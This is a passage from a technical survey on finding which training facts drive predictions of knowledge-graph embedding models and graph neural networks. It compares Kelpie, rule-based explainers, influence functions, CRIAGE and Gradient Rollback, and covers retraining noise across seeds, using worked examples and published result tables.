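Kelpie first filters the triples, considering only those that contain the subject of the prediction. For each one, it counts the steps on the shortest path from the entity at the other end to the predicted answer, ignoring edge direction. It keeps the 10, 20 or 30 triples with the shortest paths.

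The second part estimates the effect of deleting a candidate set by "post-training", which retrains a small part of the model and freezes the rest. Descriptions differ on how much is retrained. Sun and colleagues, who borrow the technique, make a copy of one entity, called a "mimic", that keeps all its facts except the deleted ones, and train only the copy's vector. According to Lonardi and colleagues, Kelpie retrains the vectors of all entities and relations in the triples connected to the subject.

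We can work through the version with one free vector by hand. In TransE, each fact about France pulls its vector towards one point, the object's vector minus the relation's. For simplicity, every vector here has a single entry, and we leave out the corrupted triples. If the training loss is the squared distance, the best position for France is the average of these points. In this example, "borders Germany" pulls France towards 9, "uses the euro" towards 6 and "member of the UN" towards 0. For the query (France, located in, ?), Europe scores best when France is at 7, and Asia scores best when France is at 1.

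| Fact deleted | New position of France | Distance from 7 (Europe) | Distance from 1 (Asia) | Rank of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| borders Germany | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| uses the euro | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| member of the UN | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

Only deleting the border with Germany changes the rank. For a necessary explanation, Kelpie uses this change as the candidate's relevance. For a sufficient one, it uses the normalized average improvement across the target entities.

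The third part searches for sets of triples. It tests single triples first and stops if one passes a relevance threshold. Otherwise it moves on to pairs, then to sets of three and four, starting with those whose members have the highest total relevance when tested alone. With 20 candidates there are 6,195 sets of up to four, and the early stop and the ordering are meant to avoid testing most of them. The ordering works poorly when facts back each other up, because each has little effect alone and the search reaches their combination late.

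Kelpie trains one vector and freezes the rest, whereas full retraining can move every vector. If the euro's pull shifted from 6 to 9 after the border triple was removed, France would settle at 4.5 and Europe would stay first, contrary to the table. The frozen vectors also still reflect the deleted fact, because Germany's vector was trained partly on its border with France. A vector trained alone on a few facts can also fit them too closely. Sun and colleagues found that mimics may keep a rank of 1 whichever facts are deleted, so they measure the change in score instead.

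Another difference is that the filter ignores facts at the answer's end. Sun and colleagues tested that restriction with their own method, and it seems to do little harm on average. Deleting up to four facts lowered the reciprocal rank by 66% when the facts were at the subject's end, 50% when they were at the answer's end, and 64% when the choice was unrestricted. Answers are often hubs such as "male" or "New York", with so many facts that losing a few makes little difference. On the dense benchmarks, however, the unrestricted choice usually did better.

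### Explanations from rules

Other methods look for regularities in the graph. AnyBURL learns rules by sampling paths. From (Alice, lives in, Netherlands) and (Netherlands, language is, Dutch), it can learn that people speak the language of the country they live in. A rule's confidence is the share of cases meeting its conditions in which its conclusion also holds. To explain a prediction, the AnyBURL explainer finds the rules that would lead to it, picks the one with the highest confidence, and returns a triple that the rule relies on.

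This takes no retraining, and the explainer does not examine the embedding model. Two models that make the same prediction would therefore get the same explanation, even if they learned it from different triples. Only deleting a triple and retraining shows whether the model relied on it.

For example, Sun and colleagues asked why the model ConvE had predicted Japan as the country of the film Porco Rosso. KGEAttack, a rule-based explainer, selected the fact that the film is an anime, using a rule with a confidence of 0.85. Deleting that fact had no effect on the prediction. Deleting the fact that the film is in Japanese lowered the prediction's reciprocal rank by 73%, although the most confident rule behind that choice had a confidence of only 0.67.

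eXpath, the method of Sun and colleagues, consults the model before it trusts a rule:

1. Find all paths of up to three steps between the subject $h$ and the answer $t$, and merge those with the same sequence of relations.
2. For the relations at both ends of each sequence, post-train a copy of the entity there without any of its facts of that relation. The relevance at the subject's end is $1 - f(h',t)/f(h,t)$, where $f$ is the model's score and $h'$ the copy. Keep the sequence only if the relevance is positive at both ends.
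3. Turn the surviving sequences into rules and keep those with a confidence of at least 0.1 that also cover at least 1% of the known cases. Add rules about properties, such as "films in the anime genre are in Japanese".
4. Score each fact by the rules that use it, and return the facts with the highest scores.

The score of a fact is

$$1 - \prod_{\phi} \big(1 - \mathrm{conf}(\phi)\, w(\phi)\big)$$

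where $\phi$ runs over the rules, $\mathrm{conf}$ is a rule's confidence, reduced if few cases support it, and $w$ is the fact's weight within the rule. With all weights at 1, four rules with confidences of 0.67, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.12 give a score of 0.84. Several mediocre rules can thus outweigh a single good one.

The rules about properties name particular entities, and they are surprisingly important. Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested how well rules could separate the FB15k-237 triples that the embedding model ComplEx accepted from those it rejected. Rules without named entities, such as "people live where they were born", achieved an AUC of 0.71. Allowing names, as in "people of English nationality speak English", raised this to 0.93. Sun and colleagues report that leaving out the property rules reduced eXpath's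 effect on the same benchmark by 42%.

*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024) introduces KGEPrisma, which derives its rules from the trained vectors. It finds the training triples whose vectors lie closest to those of the prediction, then looks for patterns that are common around these triples and rare around corrupted versions. This ties the rules to the trained model, but they are still correlations. An analyst would have to retrain the model without the facts to know what it would then predict.

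### How large are the effects?

Lonardi and colleagues compared four explainers on a ComplEx model they trained on FB15k-237: Kelpie, the AnyBURL explainer, and two that estimate effects from gradients, CRIAGE and Data Poisoning. They drew 50 random test triples that the model had ranked first and collected each method's explanations. For each method, they then deleted all 50 explanations at once and retrained the model.

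| Method | Triples deleted per prediction | Mean places lost | MRR afterwards | Still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie, up to four triples | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

Even with the strongest method, 72% of the predictions still ranked first. That method deleted almost four times as many triples as the others, for about twice the effect of deleting a single one. Whether Data Poisoning or the one-triple version of Kelpie does better depends on the measure, and in the last column they differ by one prediction out of 50.

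CRIAGE and the AnyBURL explainer have similar average values for places lost, yet with CRIAGE only two predictions moved. The figures in its row are only possible if one fell to rank 2 and the other to rank 7. Averages can hide such details, so Lonardi and colleagues advise reporting the mean change in rank together with the length of the explanations, and plotting the individual predictions. They also suggest starting with predictions that all have the same rank, as they did here, because Hits@1 then shows exactly how many moved. They call their experiments illustrative and want methods papers to run larger ones.

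The tests by Sun and colleagues were larger, with three embedding models on four benchmarks and 100 well-ranked predictions for each of the 12 combinations. They deleted the explanations, retrained and averaged the results of five runs. Their measure is the percentage by which the MRR falls:

| Method | One fact deleted | Up to four facts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 37.6 | 59.0 |
| Data Poisoning | 45.0 | – |
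| KGEAttack | 49.2 | – |
| eXpath | 49.4 | 66.3 |

When explanations are limited to one fact, eXpath does no better than KGEAttack. With up to four facts, it leads Kelpie by about seven points and takes 26 seconds per prediction, compared with Kelpie's 66. Some of the lead may come from eXpath using more facts, since Kelpie stops searching when a smaller set passes its threshold.

Taking whichever of the two explanations lowered the rank more raised the drop to 70.9%. That figure is probably too high, because picking the larger of two noisy results favors results inflated by chance during retraining.

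Both studies tested ComplEx on FB15k-237, so their results are comparable to some extent. The single-fact methods rank in the same order by MRR loss in both, with Kelpie first and CRIAGE last, assuming that KGEAttack stands in for the AnyBURL explainer. But the drops are roughly twice as big in the larger study, where the single-fact version of Kelpie lowered the MRR by 24%, compared with 12% in the other. The two teams used different predictions and training settings, and Sun and colleagues averaged over queries for the subject as well as the object, so the size of a drop means little outside its own experiment.

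### Retraining changes predictions by itself

A program that trains an embedding model starts from random vectors, shuffles the triples, draws random corrupted triples, and often switches off random parts of the model in each step (dropout). A number called the seed determines all these random choices, so two runs with different seeds give different models of the same data.

In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) measured how much runs of the same model differ across seeds. They trained seven models on three benchmarks with five seeds each. Six of the models (TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and a transformer) have no message passing, and the seventh, RGCN, is a graph neural network. Each model's runs looked almost identical by MRR. On FB15k-237, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 or less for every model they could train there.

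They then compared the predictions themselves. For two runs $I_1$ and $I_2$, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{|\nu(I_1,q,K) \cap \nu(I_2,q,K)|}{K}$$

where $Q$ is the set of test queries and $\nu(I,q,K)$ holds the $K$ best answers of run $I$ to query $q$. Two runs of RotatE shared on average only 4.3 of their ten best answers on FB15k-237, and 2.3 on WN18RR, a network of word meanings. For nearly a quarter of the queries on FB15k-237, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs. For most models and benchmarks, the overlap of the single best answer was around 0.6 or lower, so about 40% of the top answers changed with the seed.

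The vectors were also unstable. On FB15k-237, an entity in DistMult kept an average of 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbors from one run to another. Two runs that agree on a prediction may have relied on different facts, so the drivers found for one model may not apply to the other.

Message passing does not remove this instability. RGCN had an MRR of 0.415 on WN18RR (standard deviation 0.001) and 0.350 on CoDEx-S, a small graph from Wikidata (standard deviation 0.017, the highest of any model on that graph). It needed more memory than the graphics card had on FB15k-237. Méroué and colleagues report that each source of randomness alone made the predictions and vectors unstable in every model, including RGCN. Running the same seed on a different graphics card changed the results about as much as using a new seed.

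TransE was the most stable, with about eight of ten answers in common and an overlap of 0.8 or more for the best answer. This seems to conflict with the findings of Sun and colleagues, who call TransE fragile because its ranks fluctuated even when they deleted nothing. The two groups used different code and measures, so an analyst would do better to check their own model than to rely on its reputation.

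An earlier study, *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024), found milder instability. It measured only whether different runs agree that the known right answer belongs in the top $K$. According to Méroué and colleagues, it found that models with nearly identical Hits@10 still disagreed on individual triples, and that letting several models vote reduced the disagreement. When Méroué and colleagues computed a similar measure on their own runs, the models mostly agreed on whether the right answer was in the top ten. Much of the instability is therefore among the other candidates.

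The agreement on right answers is reassuring when the predicted link is a known one used as a test case. For a new link, such as a possible use of a drug, nobody knows the right answer, and the model's first choice may change if it is trained with another seed. It makes sense to check for this before looking for drivers, because a prediction that changes with the seed doesn't rest on a stable set of facts.

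### Is the change larger than the noise?

Deleting a fact and retraining once mixes the effect of removing the fact with random variation between training runs. Reusing the old seed does not separate the two, because the seed now shuffles a list with one fewer triple, which changes the batches and matches the corrupted triples with different facts. In experiments by Méroué and colleagues, changing only the order of the triples was enough to change predictions. Fixed-model removal avoids this problem because it involves no retraining.

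Suppose an analyst trains five models with a fact and five without it, and records the rank of the predicted answer. The numbers are invented:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the fact | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Without the fact | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |

Someone who used only seed 1 would see the answer fall from rank 1 to rank 4 and conclude that the fact was a driver. With seed 4, the answer rises from rank 6 to rank 1, so the same fact seems to have pushed it down the ranking. The means differ by 1.2 places, but the standard error of that difference is 1.4, so these ten runs don't show that the fact affects the answer's rank.

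Ranking many facts makes the problem worse, because some fact always comes first. If each retraining has a 10% probability of changing the answer by chance, an analyst who tests 37 facts with no real effect should still expect three or four to look like drivers.

Averaging over many predictions reduces the noise but leaves a bias. Researchers usually pick test predictions that the original model ranked at or near the top, and some of those ranked that high because of a lucky seed. On average, the test predictions will therefore fall in rank after any retraining, even on the full data. A fair test would measure this drop by retraining on the full data with new seeds, then subtract it from the drop after the deletions.

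The CRIAGE row in the first comparison shows roughly how large this drop might be. After 50 deletions and a full retraining, 48 of the 50 predictions still ranked first, so retraining alone probably displaced very few of them. Kelpie displaced 14, which is hard to attribute to chance. The noise may be larger for other models and for predictions that the original model only narrowly ranked first.

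Testing 37 candidate facts for a single prediction takes 190 training runs, with five seeds for each removed fact and five for the full data. Halving the standard error takes four times as many. If Kelpie or a rule-based method is first used to select three candidates, retraining ten times without each and ten times on the full data takes 40 runs.

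## Can gradients replace retraining?

Influence functions estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the gradients of the already trained model. The derivation relies on conditions that most trained models don't meet, so an estimate can be accurate for one kind of retraining and wrong for another.

### From a tiny change to a removal

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples. To see what one example $j$ contributes, add its loss a second time with a small weight $\epsilon$:

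$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_i(\theta) + \epsilon L_j(\theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ these are the original weights. With $\epsilon = -1/N$ the extra term cancels example $j$, which gives the weights after retraining without it. The estimate takes four steps:

1. At a minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero.
2. Raising $\epsilon$ slightly adds $\epsilon \nabla L_j$ to that gradient, so the weights have to move until it is zero again. The Hessian $H$ (the second derivatives) of the average loss determines how far: $d\theta/d\epsilon = -H^{-1}\nabla L_j$.
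3. Multiplying this slope by $-1/N$ gives the estimated change in the weights, $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L_j$.
4. Multiplying that by the gradient of the prediction score $f$ gives the estimated change in the prediction:

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_j$$

ExplaiNE, described earlier, uses the same argument for edge weights in network embeddings.

We can test the formula on France's vector from the previous section. Three facts pull the vector towards 9, 6 and 0, and the loss is the squared distance. The vector settles at 5, and the Hessian is 2.

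| Fact deleted | Estimated move of France | True move |
|---|---|---|
| borders Germany | −1.33 | −2 |
| uses the euro | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| member of the UN | +1.67 | +2.5 |

The estimates rank the facts correctly, but each is a third too small because the Hessian still includes the deleted fact. In this example the shortfall equals the share of facts deleted, so it would be less than 3% if one of 37 facts were deleted. Deleting both the border and the euro moves France by −5, but the two estimates add up to only −1.67.

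The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient in step 1 is zero. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around that minimum, so that $H$ has an inverse. A regularized linear model meets these conditions. Neural network training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions.

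The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $\lambda > 0$. This makes the inverse exist, but it also penalizes any move away from the current weights, so the formula now describes retraining with that penalty. If $\lambda$ is very large, the matrix is almost a multiple of the identity, and the formula ranks facts by the plain dot product of $\nabla f$ and $\nabla L_j$.

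An iterative method approximates $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once per prediction, without computing the full inverse of $H$. Each candidate fact then needs only its own gradient and a dot product.

### CRIAGE: triples that share the object

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) adapted this idea to embedding models in a method called CRIAGE. To keep the computation small, CRIAGE considers only training triples with the same object as the prediction, and lets only that object's vector change. For the prediction (France, located in, Europe), it can select (Germany, located in, Europe) but not (France, borders, Germany).

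CRIAGE needs a model that scores a triple as $z_{s,r}^\top e_o$, where $e_o$ is the object's vector and $z_{s,r}$ combines the vectors of the subject and the relation. In DistMult, $z_{s,r}$ is their entry-by-entry product. Setting the gradient for $e_o$ to zero after the change, and keeping only first-order terms, gives the estimated effect of removing the triple $(s', r', o)$:

$$-(1-\varphi)\; z_{s,r}^\top \big(H_o + \varphi(1-\varphi)\, z_{s',r'} z_{s',r'}^\top\big)^{-1} z_{s',r'}$$

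Here $\varphi$ is the probability that the model gives to the removed triple, and $H_o$ is the matrix of second derivatives for the object's vector alone. With 100 entries per vector, $H_o$ is 100 by 100, however large the graph is. A triple gets a high score if the combination of its subject and relation is similar to the target's. The factor $1-\varphi$ lowers the score of triples that already have a probability near 1, because they no longer change the vector much.

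The second term in the brackets is the curvature of the triple itself. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derived the formula for adding a triple and used the same term for removals. Removing a triple subtracts its curvature, so the term would need a minus sign in that case. The sign makes little difference when the object has many triples.

They tested the ranking against exact leave-one-out retraining. For a random target triple, they removed each candidate, retrained the model, and ranked the candidates by the true change in the target's score. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with that ranking, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order:

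| Ranking method | Nations | Kinship |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score for the candidate itself | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CRIAGE is almost as accurate as the full influence function, which ran out of memory on anything but very small graphs and vectors of at most ten entries. But the test graphs were small, with 14 entities in Nations and 104 in Kinship, and the averages cover only ten targets. All the candidates shared the target's object, so the test could not show what CRIAGE misses by ignoring links that do not share it. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, add that this work either retrained from already trained vectors or used unusual settings to make sure training converged. The correlations therefore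 show that the formula works when its assumptions roughly hold. On the larger FB15k-237, CRIAGE had the smallest effect of the methods compared in the previous section.

### Gradient Rollback: a record of every update

Lawrence and colleagues avoid the Hessian altogether. During training, each triple causes a series of small changes to the vectors of its two entities and its relation. Gradient Rollback adds these changes up in a separate record $\gamma$ for each triple. To estimate the effect of leaving out a triple $d'$ on a prediction $d$, it subtracts the record from the final vectors $w$ and scores the prediction again:

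$$f(w; d) - f(w - \gamma_{d'}; d)$$

The method requires neither a converged optimum nor an invertible matrix. It can also score any triple that shares an entity or the relation with the prediction, including "located in" triples about other countries, which Kelpie leaves out.

The method needs a lot of memory because it stores three vectors for each triple. Lawrence and colleagues describe the total as about the size of the model, but FB15k-237 has more than 18 triples per entity, so the stored vectors take up more than 50 times as much space as the entity vectors.

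A larger problem is that the records can keep growing after the model has settled. Suppose France starts at 0, and each training step moves it a third of the distance toward each fact's point. In the first step, the three facts move it by 3, 2 and 0, which puts it at 5. After that, the three moves cancel out and France stays at 5, but each step still adds 1.33 to the record of "borders Germany". Rolling that fact back puts France at 2 after one step, at 0.67 after two, and at −10 after ten, while retraining without the fact puts it at 3. The records grow more slowly if the step size shrinks over time, and they nearly stop growing in models that fit every training triple almost perfectly.

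Lawrence and colleagues prove that the expected error of the estimate stays below a known limit on how much a model can change when training leaves out one example. But the guess that nothing changes at all satisfies the same limit, so the proof doesn't establish that the records help. That depends on the experiments. For each test query, they deleted the training triple with the highest estimated influence on the model's top answer, retrained from scratch, and compared the result with deleting a random triple that shared an entity or the relation. These are the results for DistMult:

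| Dataset | Probability fell: Gradient Rollback | Probability fell: random | Top answer changed: Gradient Rollback | Top answer changed: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 93% | 54% | 38% | 18% |
| FB15k-237 | 77% | 59% | 38% | 35% |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 68% | 53% | 20% | 3% |

On FB15k-237, deleting a random triple changed the top answer almost as often as deleting the selected one, and with ComplEx it did so more often (69% against 65%). Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the model is less stable on this dataset. They had fixed the seeds and the corrupted triples, but retraining still changed many answers for reasons unrelated to the selected triple.

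On the Nations dataset, deleting the one triple chosen by Gradient Rollback changed the top answer for 27% of predictions, compared with 16% for the triple chosen by CRIAGE. Gradient Rollback still reached 25% when limited to triples with the same object as the prediction, so its wider choice of candidates explains little of its lead.

### Which estimates find the triples that matter?

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, compared several such estimates under the same conditions. Instance attribution methods trace a prediction back to training examples. For each of 100 test triples that the model had ranked first, every method chose one training triple to delete, always from those that share an entity with the test triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues then retrained the model.

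Besides the methods above, they tested two simpler ones. The first compares the vectors of the two triples. In DistMult, a triple's vector is the entry-by-entry product of its subject, relation and object vectors. The second compares the gradients of the two triples' losses. If the gradients are compared by dot product, this is the influence function without the Hessian.

Every MRR started at 1, and a lower value means that the deleted triples mattered more:

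| Triple deleted | WN18RR, DistMult | WN18RR, ConvE | FB15k-237, DistMult | FB15k-237, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole graph | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Random, sharing an entity | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Gradient Rollback | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | failed | 0.62 | failed |
| Most similar vector (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Most similar gradient (dot product) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
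| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

On WN18RR, influence functions clearly find triples that matter to a prediction. A dot product of gradients does about as well, without the matrix that makes influence functions slow to compute. Comparing vectors works just as well for DistMult but fails for ConvE, a deeper model whose final vectors reflect only part of what it computes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the Hessian makes little difference, which seems to conflict with the tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, where leaving it out lowered the correlation on Nations from 0.99 to 0.12. But those tests compared entire rankings, while Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only the top choice. They also added damping to the Hessian, and strong damping makes the formulas with and without the Hessian nearly equivalent. Their result justifies using gradient similarity to pick a first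 candidate, but not to order the rest of the list.

The results for FB15k-237 are much weaker evidence. Deleting random triples from anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.68, so most of the drop to 0.60 when the influence function chose the deletions would probably have happened in any retraining. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the smaller differences between methods to the graph's density, since a prediction in a dense graph may depend on a group of triples.

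CRIAGE failed on ConvE because its derivation assumes that a matrix can be inverted, and this one could not be. Gradient Rollback did no better than random choice, unlike in the paper that introduced it. Bhardwaj and colleagues give two possible reasons. The more plausible is that the method needs a separate update for each triple, while training usually processes triples in batches. The other, that the records ignore the target, is doubtful because the method scores the target again after subtracting them.

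### Why a graph neural network needs extra terms

In a network that classifies nodes, the training examples are labelled nodes, so an edge has no loss of its own to down-weight. Deleting an edge changes the vectors of nearby nodes, and therefore their losses. It also changes the graph the network uses to make predictions.

A network with a single weight $\theta$ shows both effects. Nodes $p$, $q$ and $r$ each have a feature of 1, and the only edge joins $p$ and $r$. The network adds the neighbours' features to a node's own and multiplies the sum by $\theta$. The sums are 2 for $p$, 1 for $q$ and 2 for $r$. Training on $p$ and $q$ with a squared loss and a target of 2 for each gives $\theta = 1.2$, so the output for $r$ is 2.4.

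Without the edge, all three sums are 1, retraining gives $\theta = 2$, and the output for $r$ is 2. Deleting the edge therefore lowers the output by 0.4. With the weight fixed, the output would drop by 1.2, but retraining raises it back by 0.8.

Chen and colleagues estimate the change in the weights. They treat an edge deletion as a set of replacements, in which each affected training node leaves the data with its old vector and returns with its new one:

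$$\theta' - \theta \approx -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{k} \big[\nabla \ell(z_k + \delta_k, y_k) - \nabla \ell(z_k, y_k)\big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the vector of training node $k$, $y_k$ is its label, $\ell$ is the loss and $\delta_k$ is the change in the vector. The estimate for removing a node is the same, with an extra term for the node's own loss if it was a training example. In the small example only $p$ changes. Its gradient goes from 1.6 to −1.6 and the average curvature is 5, so the estimated shift in $\theta$ is 0.32. This is in the right direction but, with only two training nodes, well short of the true shift of 0.8.

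This derivation is for Simple Graph Convolution, a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers. In this model the node vectors don't depend on the weights, so a program can compute $\delta_k$ exactly, and training amounts to logistic regression. With regularization, the loss has only one minimum, so retraining from any starting point leads to it.

Chen and colleagues removed edges and training nodes one at a time from Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, retrained the model after each removal, and recorded the change in total loss on the validation nodes. The Spearman correlation between the gradient-based estimates and the measured changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. They also report high correlations on three larger graphs, where they tested 10,000 random edges per graph.

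They also prove an upper bound on the error, which grows as the regularization gets weaker and as the deletion changes the node vectors more. On Citeseer, the correlation did fall with weaker regularization. The estimates were closer for edges between well-connected nodes, but those edges also had less influence.

*GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies nearly the same estimate to nonlinear networks, to remove the influence of deleted data from a trained model. The derivation assumes a convex loss, which nonlinear networks don't have. After 5% of the edges in Cora were deleted, the adjusted GCN reached an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of 0.822, compared with 0.821 for a retrained one. The adjustment took 0.16 seconds and retraining took 6.33. The similar scores are weak evidence that the weights changed as they would in retraining, because a network that hardly changed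 could score just as well.

Wu and colleagues recognized this and ran a harder test. They added misleading edges between nodes of different classes, trained the network, and then used their estimate to remove the edges. This recovered more of the lost performance than a plain influence function did. But the test still measures only overall performance, so it doesn't show whether the method ranks single edges correctly.

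### Heo and colleagues: nonlinear networks and new edges

In 2022, Bae and others found that the starting point of training often affects a retrained neural network more than the missing example does. Heo and colleagues build on this work. Instead of asking what full retraining would produce, they ask how the existing weights would shift if further training had to accommodate the edited graph while keeping the network close to its current state. This question has a well-defined answer in a nonlinear network.

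They define these shifted weights as the minimum of three terms, and call the result a proximal Bregman response function:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_v D\big(h_v^{G,\theta}, h_v^{G,\theta_s}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s\rVert^2 + \epsilon \sum_v \big[L(h_v^{G,\theta}) - L(h_v^{G',\theta})\big]$$

The trained network's weights are $\theta_s$, the output for training node $v$ on graph $G$ is $h_v^{G,\theta}$, and the edited graph is $G'$. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved. For a squared loss, it is the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights near their old values. With $\epsilon = -1/N$, the last term favors weights that give a low loss on the edited graph and a high loss on the original one.

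At $\epsilon = 0$, the trained weights are a minimum by construction, since they make both of the remaining terms zero. Training therefore doesn't have to have converged. The Hessian gives way to the matrix

$$K = J^\top H_h J + \lambda I$$

where $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights and $H_h$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Common losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex in the outputs even when they are not convex in the weights. The first part of $K$ therefore never curves downwards, and any positive $\lambda$ guarantees an inverse.

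The full estimate of the effect of editing an edge $u$–$v$ has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla_\theta f^\top K^{-1} \sum_{w} \big[\nabla L(h_w^{G}) - \nabla L(h_w^{G'})\big] \;\mp\; \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{vu}}\Big)$$

The first part, a sum over the training nodes $w$, is the effect of the shifted weights. The second part accounts for the change in message passing and is an edge gradient of the kind described earlier for trained models. It has a minus sign for a deletion and a plus sign for an insertion. The formula also works for edges that don't exist yet, because an absent edge has an entry of 0 in the adjacency matrix.

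For node $r$ in the small example, the first part without damping is +0.64 and the second is −1.2. Their total of −0.56 is fairly close to the true −0.4. An estimate that covered only the weights would have had the wrong sign. Heo and colleagues point out that the estimates of Chen and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues cover only the weights.

On Cora, with a four-layer GCN, the two parts were similar in size but only weakly correlated. Rankings by fixed-model removal and by retraining are therefore poor substitutes for each other in that network.

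Their accuracy tests used three outputs: the validation loss, a measure of how much information from distant nodes reaches each node, and the Dirichlet energy, which measures how much the vectors of neighbouring nodes differ. For the four-layer GCN on Cora, the correlation between estimated and actual effects reached 0.95. It stayed above 0.8 on the other datasets (Citeseer, Pubmed and two graphs of Wikipedia pages) and for two other architectures, GAT and ChebNet, with two layers each. These results cover deletions and insertions. The method of Wu and colleagues reached correlations of only 0.09 on the measure of distant information and 0.14 on the Dirichlet energy.

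### Which retraining do the estimates predict?

The comparison between 0.95 and 0.09 is less direct than it looks, because Heo and colleagues measured the "actual" effect differently for the two methods. For their own, they started from the trained weights and minimized the three-part objective above. For the other, they trained the network again on the edited graph from the original starting point. Part of the gap could come from the second target being harder to predict. The correlations in this area therefore mean little without the kind of retraining behind them:

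| Estimate | Retraining in the test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | Without one triple, probably from trained vectors or with settings chosen for convergence | Order of all candidates, on two tiny graphs |
| Gradient Rollback | From scratch, with the same seeds and corrupted triples | Effect of the top triples |
| Chen and colleagues | To the single minimum of a linear model | Order of edges and nodes by validation loss |
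| Heo and colleagues | Further training from the existing weights | Correlation for three properties of the whole graph |

Further training from the existing weights removes most of the noise that new random seeds add. But a network trained without an edge from the start might have learned to rely on other edges, and further training can't show this if the weights have to stay near their old values.

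In their one result that bears on ordinary training, Heo and colleagues used the estimates to edit the edges that seemed to raise the validation loss, then trained networks on the edited graphs. Test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on CiteSeer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on PubMed, while random deletions changed it by at most 0.1 points. The gain on Cora is about twice the standard deviation between runs, but the gains on CiteSeer and PubMed are each less than one standard deviation. The estimates therefore still seem somewhat useful for networks trained on the new graph, at least for the edges with the most extreme estimates.

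None of the tests on graph neural networks measured the output for a single node or the score of a single link. The formulas cover both cases, because $f$ can be any smooth function of the weights and the graph, but an estimate that works for the loss over 500 validation nodes may be less accurate for one of them. A link predictor's training examples are usually the edges themselves, so deleting an edge changes the messages and also removes a loss term. The estimate would need an extra term to account for the removed loss, like the one that Chen and colleagues use for a deleted training node.

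Accuracy also declines when many facts are removed at once, because the weights then change more than a first-order estimate can capture. When Heo and colleagues inserted 100 edges together, the correlation for the validation loss was still 0.84, but the estimates were visibly less accurate than for 10 or 20 edges. They name deep networks as another open problem, and they tested networks with at most four layers.

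## What if several facts support the same prediction?

Removing facts one at a time can completely miss a fact's influence if another fact has the same effect. Suppose a model adds 1 to a prediction's score if the graph contains fact A, fact B, or both, and adds 0.2 if it contains fact C. With all three facts, the score is 1.2.

| Removed | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 |
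| C | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 |

The weakest fact ranks first, and neither A nor B counts as a driver, although the score depends almost entirely on the two of them together. Retraining the model without A has the same problem, because the new model can use B instead.

Real networks often produce milder versions of this. Suppose the raw score for a class is −3 without A and B, and each of them adds 6. The raw score is then 9 with both facts, 3 with one and −3 with neither, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of 0.9999, 0.95 and 0.05. Removing one fact lowers the probability by 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. Measuring the change in the raw score instead would solve the problem here, since each removal lowers it by 6. It doesn't help in a network that keeps only the largest message from a node's neighbours, because removing one of two identical messages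 changes nothing.

Some facts support a prediction only together, like the two arcs of a single route in the four-node example. If the score is 1 when D and E are both present and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the two credits add up to twice the score. Chemistry has plausible examples. When Muschalik and colleagues examined a network that detects benzene rings, the largest positive joint effect in one molecule came from all six atoms of the ring together. To the extent that the ring affects the score only when it is complete, removing one atom at a time gives each atom credit for the whole ring.

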